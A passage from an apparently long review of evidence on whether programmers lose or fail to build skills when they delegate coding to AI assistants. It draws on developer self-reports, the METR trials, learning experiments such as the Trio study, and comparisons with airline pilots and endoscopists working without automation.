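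Programmers also discuss other people's decline on public forums. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and used "skill atrophy" as one of their categories. One poster quoted in that category accuses "many in our field" of letting their brains rot. Another asks how anyone will become an experienced engineer if AI does the work that used to train beginners, which is a worry about skill formation. The researchers found the posts by searching for "AI slop", so they were bound to find mostly critics.

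First-hand accounts are more useful when the writer describes an attempt to work unaided, as Malouf (2026) does in *Stack Underflow*. Malouf, an engineer at a large technology company with more than ten years of coding experience, hands much of his work to an agent. He took a coding test, partly to see whether he still could, and got stuck almost at once on an exercise involving a tree, a structure in which each item of data can branch into others. He understood the problem well enough to teach the solution, but he couldn't write it in Java and gave up.

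This is roughly what the theory of memory predicts. Malouf remembered the concepts but could no longer quickly recall the syntax for them. However, he reports no earlier score on a similar test, and programmers studied for exercises like this long before they had assistants, because most jobs rarely require building a tree from scratch. He also stopped early, so we can't tell whether he would have recalled the syntax after 20 minutes of trying.

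The best-known report of declining skill comes from Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla. In *LLM Coding Notes* (Karpathy, 2026), he wrote on 26 January that he did 80% of his coding by hand and with autocomplete in November 2025, and that agents did 80% of it in December. According to The Decoder, he said that his ability to write code by hand was slowly atrophying. He also said that writing code and reviewing it are different abilities, and that someone can stay good at reviewing after losing the ability to write.

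Karpathy had relied mainly on agents for about two months, which is a reason to be cautious about his account. At the monthly rate that Tatel estimated, even a recent trainee would lose only about 0.16 standard deviations in that time, which would be hard to notice. Someone with Karpathy's experience should lose less. He may have noticed that syntax came to mind more slowly or that writing code by hand had become tedious, neither of which would mean that he had lost much skill.

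Job interviews test unaided ability more strictly, because many employers still forbid AI in them. In KSL's *AI is changing this job so fast*, the developer David Barajas said that none of his five or six interviews over several months had allowed AI tools. One programmer wrote on a forum about failing a Python screening interview after leaving most of the coding to a language model for more than a year, and blamed atrophy. The programmer had a strong reason to try, but there was no earlier result to compare with, and nerves or lack of preparation can also make capable people fail interviews.

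Other programmers report no decline. A forum user with 35 years' experience claimed to have learned more about languages and tools in a few years of working with agents than in all the years before, and still felt far better than the agents at making decisions about systems. One engineer told Vella and Blincoe that an assistant had helped them understand new concepts, while another complained of getting a working solution without learning why it worked. None of these people describes testing their skills without AI, so programmers who report no decline may have lost skills without noticing.

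Self-reports can overstate or understate skill loss. Programmers who feel they are declining are more likely to write about it than those who notice no change, so published accounts probably exaggerate how common decline is. But *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that people often play down their own loss of skill because they want to look competent. It adds that working through an AI can feel like practice even when the person could no longer do the task alone.

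Programmers can misjudge even their own speed. Vella and Blincoe cite a trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet estimated that it had made them 20% faster. A gradual loss of skill over several years, which nobody is measuring, should be even harder to judge.

Malouf, Karpathy and the interviewee who failed all describe trouble writing code by hand, which makes that skill a good candidate for testing. Malouf says his knowledge of architecture survived, but this does not show that design skills are safe, because their loss would take longer to notice.

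### Developers who will not work without AI

METR, the research organisation that ran the trial of developers' speed, began a second trial in August 2025 and struggled to find people willing to work without AI (METR, 2026). In both trials, developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The second trial involved 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience, and more than 800 tasks.

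More developers than before declined to take part in METR's study because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Another avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. A third compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

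This reluctance had already appeared in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described withholding tasks from the trial that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI help.

METR thinks developers held back mainly because they expected more help from AI than before, and that its cut in their pay, from $150 to $50 an hour, probably contributed. These refusals don't show that developers can no longer do the work, since a developer with undiminished skill would also rather spend two hours on a task than 20. METR did not test whether anyone's unaided work had become slower or worse.

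The refusals also distort METR's measurement. If developers withhold the tasks on which AI would help most, the remaining tasks will make AI look less useful than it is. Because of this selection effect, METR considers its new estimates very weak evidence. For the ten developers who took part in both trials, METR estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% in the second trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase.

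Even a precise estimate of that speed-up could not show atrophy, because the speed-up grows both when the tools improve and when the developers get slower at working alone. METR believes the tools have improved. Separating the two causes would require comparing the same developers' unaided work in early 2025 and a year later. METR has published the data from both trials, but even that comparison would be inconclusive, because the developers chose different tasks each time and, by the second trial, had begun to leave out the ones they least wanted to do alone.

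The refusals are better evidence of disuse than of lost ability. A developer who keeps her most daunting tasks out of a trial so she can use AI on them doesn't practice doing them unaided. If she does the same in her ordinary work, her skill at hard problems could decline while she still handles easy ones herself.

### The missing retest

No published study appears to have tested experienced programmers, followed them through months of delegation and then tested them again without AI.

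The closest evidence comes from a study of competitive programmers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practising programming puzzles and entering rated contests, from 2018 to 2025. He could not see who used AI, so he looked for possible signs of it in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. He also identified users who had reached either of two elite competitions that ban AI and supervise entrants in person.

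Among users who had not reached those competitions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the trace of AI use was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached them, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. This difference between the groups was close to zero for people who joined the site before AI tools appeared and largest for those who joined afterwards.

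Yao suggests that some people let AI replace their practice while others use it to practise better, and that the elite competitions admit mostly the second kind. His results bear on skill formation, because they concern how fast people improved, and the pattern could have appeared without anyone getting worse. The traces are also ambiguous, because a programmer who is getting better will solve more problems at the first attempt. The ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided ability because they came from unsupervised contests, where users could have had AI help.

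A Syracuse University project addresses the question more directly but is not designed to measure skill loss. According to *iSchool Professor Awarded $50K to Study AI’s Impact on Coding Skills* (2025), Kevin Crowston and his colleagues received $50,000 for a pilot year. They planned to study students in an introductory Python course and to interview 40 people who write software for scientific research. The interviews ask whether these programmers worry about their own abilities, so they will produce more self-reports. *Rethinking Programming Skills in the Age of Generative AI*, a conceptual paper from the same team (Bolici, Crowston and colleagues), proposes that a skilled programmer now needs to frame tasks, design prompts and interpret output.

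A proper retest would need a comparison group that works without AI for months, and METR's experience suggests that such a group would be hard to recruit. METR has considered assigning each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none, but expects that this would worsen the bias in who agrees to take part. The people most willing to abstain would probably be those who already delegate least, and some might use AI in secret. Paying them would also be expensive. At METR's lower rate, the whole Syracuse grant would cover 1,000 hours, or one programmer for about six months.

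The study would also need to be large. By the standard formula, a comparison of two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect size the researchers hope to detect, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Suppose programmers who delegate everything lose skill at Tatel's rate of 0.08 standard deviations a month. After six months, d would be 0.48, and each group would need about 68 people. If long experience protects them and d is only 0.2, each group would need about 392.

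Testing people at the start reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can adjust for each person's initial skill. If scores on the first test have a correlation of 0.7 with later scores, the required numbers fall by about half, to 35 and 200 per group. But researchers also have to recruit extra people to cover dropouts. Vella and Blincoe asked for only two 15-minute questionnaires, six months apart, and 40% of their eligible participants did not complete the second. At that rate, a study that needed 200 people per group at the end would have to start with about 333.

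The way programmers delegate also changes within six months. Between the two questionnaires, 82% of Vella and Blincoe's matched participants changed the set of tools they used. A study could begin with people accepting suggested lines and end with the same people supervising agents, and its result would average two different kinds of skill disuse.

Employers that ban AI in interviews could run a cheaper version, since they may still have each engineer's unaided score from when they were hired. They could give those engineers an equally difficult test now. Most people study before an interview, so scores would probably fall even if nobody had lost any skill at work. Employers would learn more by comparing engineers who had delegated nearly everything since they were hired with colleagues who had similar starting scores but had delegated little.

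## What do experiments show about learning with an assistant?

Nobody has run that long retest, but an experiment on learning takes only an hour or two, and researchers published several in 2026. In most of them, researchers gave a random half of the participants an assistant, set everyone the same work, then took the assistant away and tested both groups. The participants were usually learning something new, so the results are mainly about skill formation.

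Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran the best known of these experiments through Anthropic's fellowship programme and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. *Agents That Teach* cites it as evidence of skill erosion. All 52 participants had more than a year's experience of Python and wrote it at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programming. Asynchronous code lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a reply from a database.

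After a short warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They first wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half of them also had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The researchers paid participants a flat $150, told them that a quiz would follow, and asked them to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

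The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on debugging, code reading and the concepts behind Trio. Participants could not use AI for it. Shen and Tamkin left out questions that required writing code so that syntax errors would not affect the scores. The results therefore don't cover writing code by hand, the skill that Malouf and Karpathy thought they were losing.

According to Anthropic's published summary, the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The effect size was 0.738 in favour of working without the assistant. With 26 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 1.30 by the usual approximation, so the true effect could be small or very large. People with the assistant finished in about 23 minutes on average, rather than 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But everyone with the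 assistant completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin suggest that both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but only the group without the assistant got much practice fixing it. Participants without the assistant ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those who had it. Participants could learn about the library from some of these errors. For example, Python issues a warning when a program sets up an asynchronous job and never waits for it to run, and a programmer who fixes this alone must work out how Trio schedules jobs. This fits the generation effect. But the researchers did not plan the breakdown by question type in advance, and each of the three types had only about five questions.

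### The 17% headline

Anthropic reported that the AI group "scored 17% lower", which is slightly too high. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15%. A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the group without AI at about 65%, which is consistent with the smaller figure. The phrase is also ambiguous, because a fall from 65% to 50% is 15 percentage points but 23% of the original score. The error does not affect the effect size, which is calculated from the raw points.

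Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for three years or less, although the summary also describes them as "mostly junior". Some of those years may have been at school or as a hobby, so someone with seven years of coding could still hold a junior job. People without the assistant scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that long experience gives little protection when the material is new.

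Participants took the quiz within minutes of finishing the tasks, so their scores reflect what they learned in the session, not what they would have remembered a week later. The groups also differed a little before the experiment. Six people in the no-AI group got full marks on a short quiz about asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin adjusted for how fast people completed the warm-up, which left the effect almost unchanged at 0.725, but they do not report adjusting for the earlier quiz.

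The researchers had trouble getting people to work without AI. In their first pilot study, with 39 people, 35% of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, with 107 people and explicit warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings for cheating. Secret use of AI makes the two groups more alike, so it would tend to hide an effect, especially in experiments where nobody watches the participants.

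The last pilot, with 20 people, produced an effect of 1.7, more than twice that of the main study. Small pilots often produce inflated effects, so Shen and Tamkin had planned the main study around half the pilot's effect. They had also made the main tasks easier for people working alone by adding hints about ordinary Python syntax, which had nothing to do with Trio but had slowed several of those people in the pilot.

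### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
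| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the people who had no assistant. This doesn't necessarily mean that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it the right questions.

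The table can't establish that, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already has a rough idea of asynchronous programming can ask about one concept and continue alone, while someone who is lost is more likely to paste in one error after another. The people who kept asking for fixes were the slowest and scored the lowest, as we would expect if they had been struggling from the start. The researchers defined the six patterns after seeing the recordings, and the best score in the table comes from a group of two people. Anthropic states that the analysis does not establish a causal link.

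The recordings cast doubt on the popular advice to type out generated code instead of pasting it. Nine people retyped the assistant's code, and their quiz scores were not noticeably different from those of nine others who pasted it. Those who retyped took about as long as people who had no assistant, while those who pasted finished fastest.

The second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how much self-selection can distort such comparisons. Afterwards, people in the AI group were asked how they had used the assistant. Again, only asking for answers looks harmful. The 61% who had mostly done so solved 65% of the final, unaided problems, while the 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the comparison group's 77%.

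But the remaining 12% said that they had not used the assistant, and they solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, which had also worked alone. Ignoring an assistant is unlikely to have improved their skills, so people who were already good at fractions probably saw no need for help. A pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but its three easy problems could not have separated good solvers from very good ones. If self-selection can raise one group's score by 12 points, it could also account for much of the 12-point deficit among the people who asked for answers.

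### Working with a coding agent

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, GPT-4o answered questions in a side panel, and participants had to copy its code into their own files themselves. Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to impair learning more, since users have less to do with an agent. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*, but measured what participants knew about the particular code they had submitted.

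Balepur and colleagues asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half of the students had an agent that edited their files directly, and they could accept or reject each change. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and would give only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt nearly everything themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1. The researchers chose a restricted chatbot over a ban on AI partly because bans are hard to enforce. Because no group worked without AI, the experiment can't show how either tool compares with no help.

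Students with the agent built a more complete game in less time. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Question about one's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names occur in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets comes from it? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this part for? | 63% | 86% |
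| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types, the scores were about 67% and 84%. The largest gap was in recognising snippets, where guessing would earn 50%. People naturally recognise what they have typed, and failing to do so isn't much of a handicap when the two snippets do the same thing. The gap in explaining what a part is for is more worrying. The groups scored about the same on predicting the effect of a change, which is the closest type to debugging. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that students who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves.

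The students with the agent also had more to remember. Their game logic averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for the others, largely because they had met more of the requirements. Among students with the agent, those with shorter files tended to score better.

Next, every student had 20 minutes to extend the game, with only the restricted chatbot to help. They had to let a player win with all four corners, colour the symbols and add a reset button. The two groups did about equally well. In a simplified model, Balepur and colleagues estimated that having used the agent raised accuracy on the extension by 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 16-point loss to a 24-point gain. This estimate included a gain of about 18 points from starting with a more complete game and a loss of about 20 from understanding it less well.

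Balepur and colleagues also compared students whose first versions were equally complete, and found that those who had used the agent did worse at extending them. They take this as evidence that the agent impairs later work, but matching students this way tends to compare strong programmers who used the chatbot with average ones who used the agent. Students had to be fairly good at web programming to build a complete game with the chatbot, whereas weak and strong students scored about the same with the agent. The researchers also adjusted for a 12-question test of background knowledge, which reduces this problem but is too short to remove it. Comparing the two groups without these adjustments is safer, and by that measure the agent's users had neither gained nor lost much.

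Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while those who kept prompting, which accepted the changes automatically, averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had also done better on the background test (71% against 60%), so prior skill may explain part of the difference. Their comprehension average was still lower than the chatbot group's.

Students who rated their own understanding of their code higher tended to score higher, so they could tell how well they understood it. Students who had used the agent recognised that they understood less but still preferred it because it was quick and easy. The amount of code is a less likely explanation for the comprehension gap that Oertel and her co-authors found, because their participants wrote single methods. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that people know generated code less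 well than code they wrote, whether or not their general skill changes.

### Weaker learning or faster forgetting?

Programmers who work with an assistant might know less afterwards because they learned less or because they forgot more quickly. A single test can't distinguish the two, so Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people twice. They gave first-year students at an Australian university 30 minutes to complete three short tasks in the programming language C, using either ChatGPT or Google search with its AI features turned off. The students answered ten open questions from memory immediately afterwards, and the same ten again 48 hours later. The questions covered general programming concepts and details of the code the students had submitted. The researchers analysed results for 55 students.

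| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the code itself | 89% | 69% |
| Recall immediately afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |

Students with ChatGPT wrote better code but remembered less about it. The gap in recall was 12 points at first and 13 points two days later, which suggests that they learned less initially, with no sign that they forgot faster.

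On the Bjorks' theory, the two groups should have differed in how quickly they forgot, since a memory with less storage strength should become inaccessible sooner. The experiment may not have revealed a difference because two days is a short gap and because answering the questions the first time was itself retrieval practice, which would help both groups remember. With only 55 people, it could also have missed a modest difference. One of the ten questions asked students to write out a line of their own code. Over the two days, the share who could recall nothing rose from 24% to 41% in the ChatGPT group and stayed at 4% in the search group. But the share who could recall a line accurately fell more in the search group, from 85% to 65%, than in the ChatGPT group, from 48% to 45%. Bergh and Vassar did not test these changes statistically.

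The delayed test in the C experiment also helps address a doubt about the Trio experiment. Liu and colleagues found that people who have just lost an assistant give up more readily, so the AI group may have done badly on the Trio quiz partly because they made less effort. That effect should wear off with time, but students in the C experiment still showed the gap two days after losing ChatGPT.

Students with ChatGPT also spent less time on the work, an average of 16.4 minutes compared with 24.1 for students with web search. On the third and hardest task, three people with ChatGPT finished in under a minute. The ChatGPT group may have remembered less simply because they had looked at the code for less time. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time, because the assistant caused the difference and adjusting for it would raise the same problem as matching students on their first version of a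 game. It may make little practical difference to a programmer whether she learned less per minute or stopped sooner, since programmers usually use an assistant to save time.

In the ChatGPT group, 15 of the 29 students pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the solution. The other 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar don't give separate recall scores for these 14. One student asked ChatGPT to act as a tutor and give only questions and hints, but the conversation went in circles, ChatGPT contradicted itself, and the student ran out of time on the second task. Tools designed to teach may do better than a general chatbot asked to act as a tutor.

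### Giving up, and doing less of the thinking

Two more experiments are relevant to effort, though neither involved programming. In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues used practice questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test. People who had lost access to the assistant answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the comparison group.

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why people might give up sooner. The first is that after an assistant has finished several problems in seconds, a few minutes of unaided work feels unusually slow, which makes the assistant more attractive. The second is that people who never struggle through a problem don't find out that they could have solved it. The experiments tested neither explanation, though the first resembles what METR's developers said about working without AI.

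Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, let people give up points for help with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the correct order of six objects. The 124 participants, all with university degrees, worked alone for about eight minutes, then in one of three groups for 20 minutes, then alone again. Two groups could click a button at any time to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal where one object belonged. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. The third group had no help.

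All three groups got faster. The group without help improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, the group with expensive help by 1.66, and the group with cheap help by 1.32. We would expect this order if help displaces learning, but the evidence for it is weak. Wu and colleagues report the difference between no help and cheap help at a one-sided threshold of 10%, and a conventional two-sided test would give a probability of about 20% for a gap that large by chance. In the final stage all three groups were equally accurate, but the group that had bought cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for the group without help. The manipulation was also fairly mild, since 33 of the 82 people who could buy help never did.

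Wu and colleagues also looked at how people had spent the middle 20 minutes. Those who worked alone for a larger share of that time before asking for help improved more, while the number of times they asked made no difference. Trying for a few minutes before turning to the assistant therefore seems sensible, but this finding is open to the same doubts as the six patterns in the Trio study. The participants decided for themselves how long to try, and the interval around the estimate only just excludes zero.

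### Experiments that found no harm

The earliest of these experiments found that an assistant did not hold learners back. Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, spent three weeks teaching Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. About half had access to Codex during the lessons. This was an early OpenAI model that turned descriptions into code, not the company's later coding agent of the same name.

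Each of the 45 exercises had two parts. Learners first wrote a program, with Codex if they had it, and then modified a working program without Codex. The Codex group scored 80% on the first part and the other group 44%. On the second part, the Codex group scored 66% and the other group 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then tested everyone without Codex a day after the lessons ended and again a week later. Bergh and Vassar report that neither test showed a significant effect on what the learners retained.

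This is surprising because learners who used Codex submitted its code unchanged about half of the time. The second part of each exercise may have protected them, since they had to understand the program well enough to change it by hand a few minutes later. They also had instructors who explained what was wrong with each failed attempt. Programmers at work seldom have such exercises or instructors. The study was also small, with 33 and 36 people in the groups. It had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if that effect was about 0.67 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed a moderate one.

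A more recent experiment, on essay writing, found a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. Students who were free to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later (effect sizes of 0.28 and 0.21). They also wrote better essays without AI at the second session.

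The two groups spent the same amount of time on average, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. Only 9% used it mainly to do the writing for them, and their essays were no longer better than average once they had to work alone.

Equal time cannot be the whole explanation, because the two groups in the Trio experiment also spent nearly equal time, yet the AI group learned less. The participants' goals are a more likely explanation. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and paid them for performance, while Shen and Tamkin asked the Trio participants to finish quickly and paid everyone the same. The tests also differed, since remembering how carbon capture works is a different skill from finding a fault in a program. Most working programmers are more like the Trio participants,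 because they have deadlines and aren't rewarded for what they understand at the end.

### From weaker learning to atrophy

Trattner points out that people can score below those who practised actively without falling below their own starting level. The programmers who averaged 50% on the Trio quiz had probably learned something about the library, just less than the others. In the puzzle experiment, even the people with cheap help finished well above where they had started.

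The programming experiments support one premise of the argument for atrophy, that working through an assistant exercises a skill less than working alone does. Delegation can cause a skill to fade only if this is true. The programmers with GPT-4o learned less about Trio than the others did, especially about debugging. If they had learned as much, delegation would look like a reasonable form of practice, and there would be less reason to expect atrophy. General findings on memory also suggest that debugging is among the skills that fade fairly fast.

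However, keeping a skill probably takes less practice than acquiring it. An experienced programmer who reads an assistant's fix for a rounding error may recognise the mistake and refresh her knowledge of it, while a newcomer reading the same fix learns very little. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which using an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Drafting patents is very different from debugging, but the result is a reason not to assume that experienced people lose the skills that beginners fail to learn.

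Over several years, failing to learn can look much like atrophy. Suppose a programmer relies on ten libraries and her employer replaces two of them every year. If she lets an assistant handle each new one, after five years she will know none of her current ten well, even if she remembers the old ones perfectly. She would feel that she had become worse at her job, and she would do badly on a test that used her current tools. A retest could separate the two causes by including one library she mastered before she began to delegate and another she has used only through an assistant. If she had not practiced either by hand since she began to delegate, a lower score than before on the old library would be evidence of atrophy, while a poor score on only the new one would mean that she had never learned it.

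## What happened to skill in other occupations that automated?

No one has properly retested programmers yet, but researchers have observed airline pilots, endoscopists and accountants working without tools they had come to rely on. Nearly all of these people had once worked without those tools, so their experience is more direct evidence about atrophy than a quiz on a new library.

### Airline pilots

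Pilots can switch off an airliner's automation in layers. The autopilot moves the controls, while the flight director only displays which way to steer. A separate flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from point to point. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) switched off different layers to find out which skills pilots had kept.

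The participants were 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged 17,844 flight hours. Each flew NASA's simulator of that aircraft into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. The copilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out orders but did not offer advice or point out problems.

The pilots had little recent practice flying by hand. Eleven at least sometimes turned off the autopilot to maintain their skills, but only two also turned off the flight director. They still flew fairly well. During arrivals, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 8% of the time with the autopilot on, 23% of the time when steering by hand with the flight director, and 15% of the time without either. These differences could be due to chance. Oddly, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 38% of their speed targets with the flight director on and only 6% with it off.

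Navigation was harder for the pilots. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them find their way with charts and radio beacons. All 16 had trained extensively with beacons, but none still practised.

| Task without the flight management computer | Pilots who got it wrong (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
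| Recognise the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the correct heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without a navigation error. The pilots could still operate the beacon equipment, but they made mistakes when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work".

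The researchers also disabled the cockpit's warnings and secretly introduced three instrument faults. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters. All five who didn't check drifted more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the 11 who checked. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 pilots followed them until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times.

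The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were much better at noticing a fault than at locating it, and a programmer debugging a wrong invoice total also has to do both. Some of the pilots had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they did no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

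About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues think pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills, while those who turn it on and stop paying attention lose them.

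If this is right, programmers could keep their skills by paying close attention to an agent's work. But with only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. Also, a pilot who is distracted on the day of the test will make more errors, however well he has kept his skills.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots. Still, pilots have to pass tests of instrument flying to get their licences, so we can be much surer that they once had these skills than we can be about most programmers. A 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did have a baseline. They trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their skill at controlling the aircraft but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the steps.

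Pilots get worse at flying by hand when they don't practise. In a 2010 study cited by Casner and his co-authors, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues had airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand with one engine out. Pilots who had flown by hand more in recent weeks did better, and this recent practice mattered more than their total experience. *Flying the Needles* similarly found that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings than short-haul pilots, were less accurate at following the radio beams that lead to a runway. Airlines don't assign pilots to fleets at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, both results suggest that even a programmer with 20 years' experience may get worse without practice.

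Regulators treat some flying skills as perishable. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still legally fly without passengers in good visibility, but loses the right to fly by instruments, a task that demands more thinking, after only six months.

These rules don't address an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has relied largely on advice for that problem. Its safety alert on hand-flying, *SAFO 17007* (2017), covered basics such as the relationship between pitch and engine power. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which the agency still lists as active, is fuller and recommends practices to airlines and training centres for hand-flying, managing automation and monitoring the aircraft's path. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*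 reported that the FAA wanted airlines to give pilots suitable opportunities to fly by hand because some airlines were requiring too much use of automation.

### Endoscopists

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how this rate changed at four Polish clinics, which in late 2021 introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

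The clinics were in a trial that randomly switched the tool on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those from tool-off days in the three months after. Detection fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The trial randomised the days but not the two periods, and the clinics' work changed considerably between periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may have searched less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

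The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, and doctors find adenomas much less often in patients under 60. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall remained. But they could not adjust for differences the clinics had not recorded.

With the tool on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, which is also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. In earlier trials, AI had raised detection by about 8 percentage points, so detection with the tool should have risen if nothing else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because using it had made doctors worse at working without it. It is at least as likely that the second group of patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that busier doctors missed more of them with or without the tool.

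The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two clinics with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, but unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

Even if the tool caused the whole decline, it probably did not do so through disuse. The doctors still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first. Three months of slightly reduced practice should have very little effect on a skill that someone has exercised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. If so, the doctors were more like the people who gave up on fractions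 after losing an assistant than like people who had forgotten a skill. A missed adenoma harms the patient either way, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully needs a different remedy from one who has forgotten how to look.

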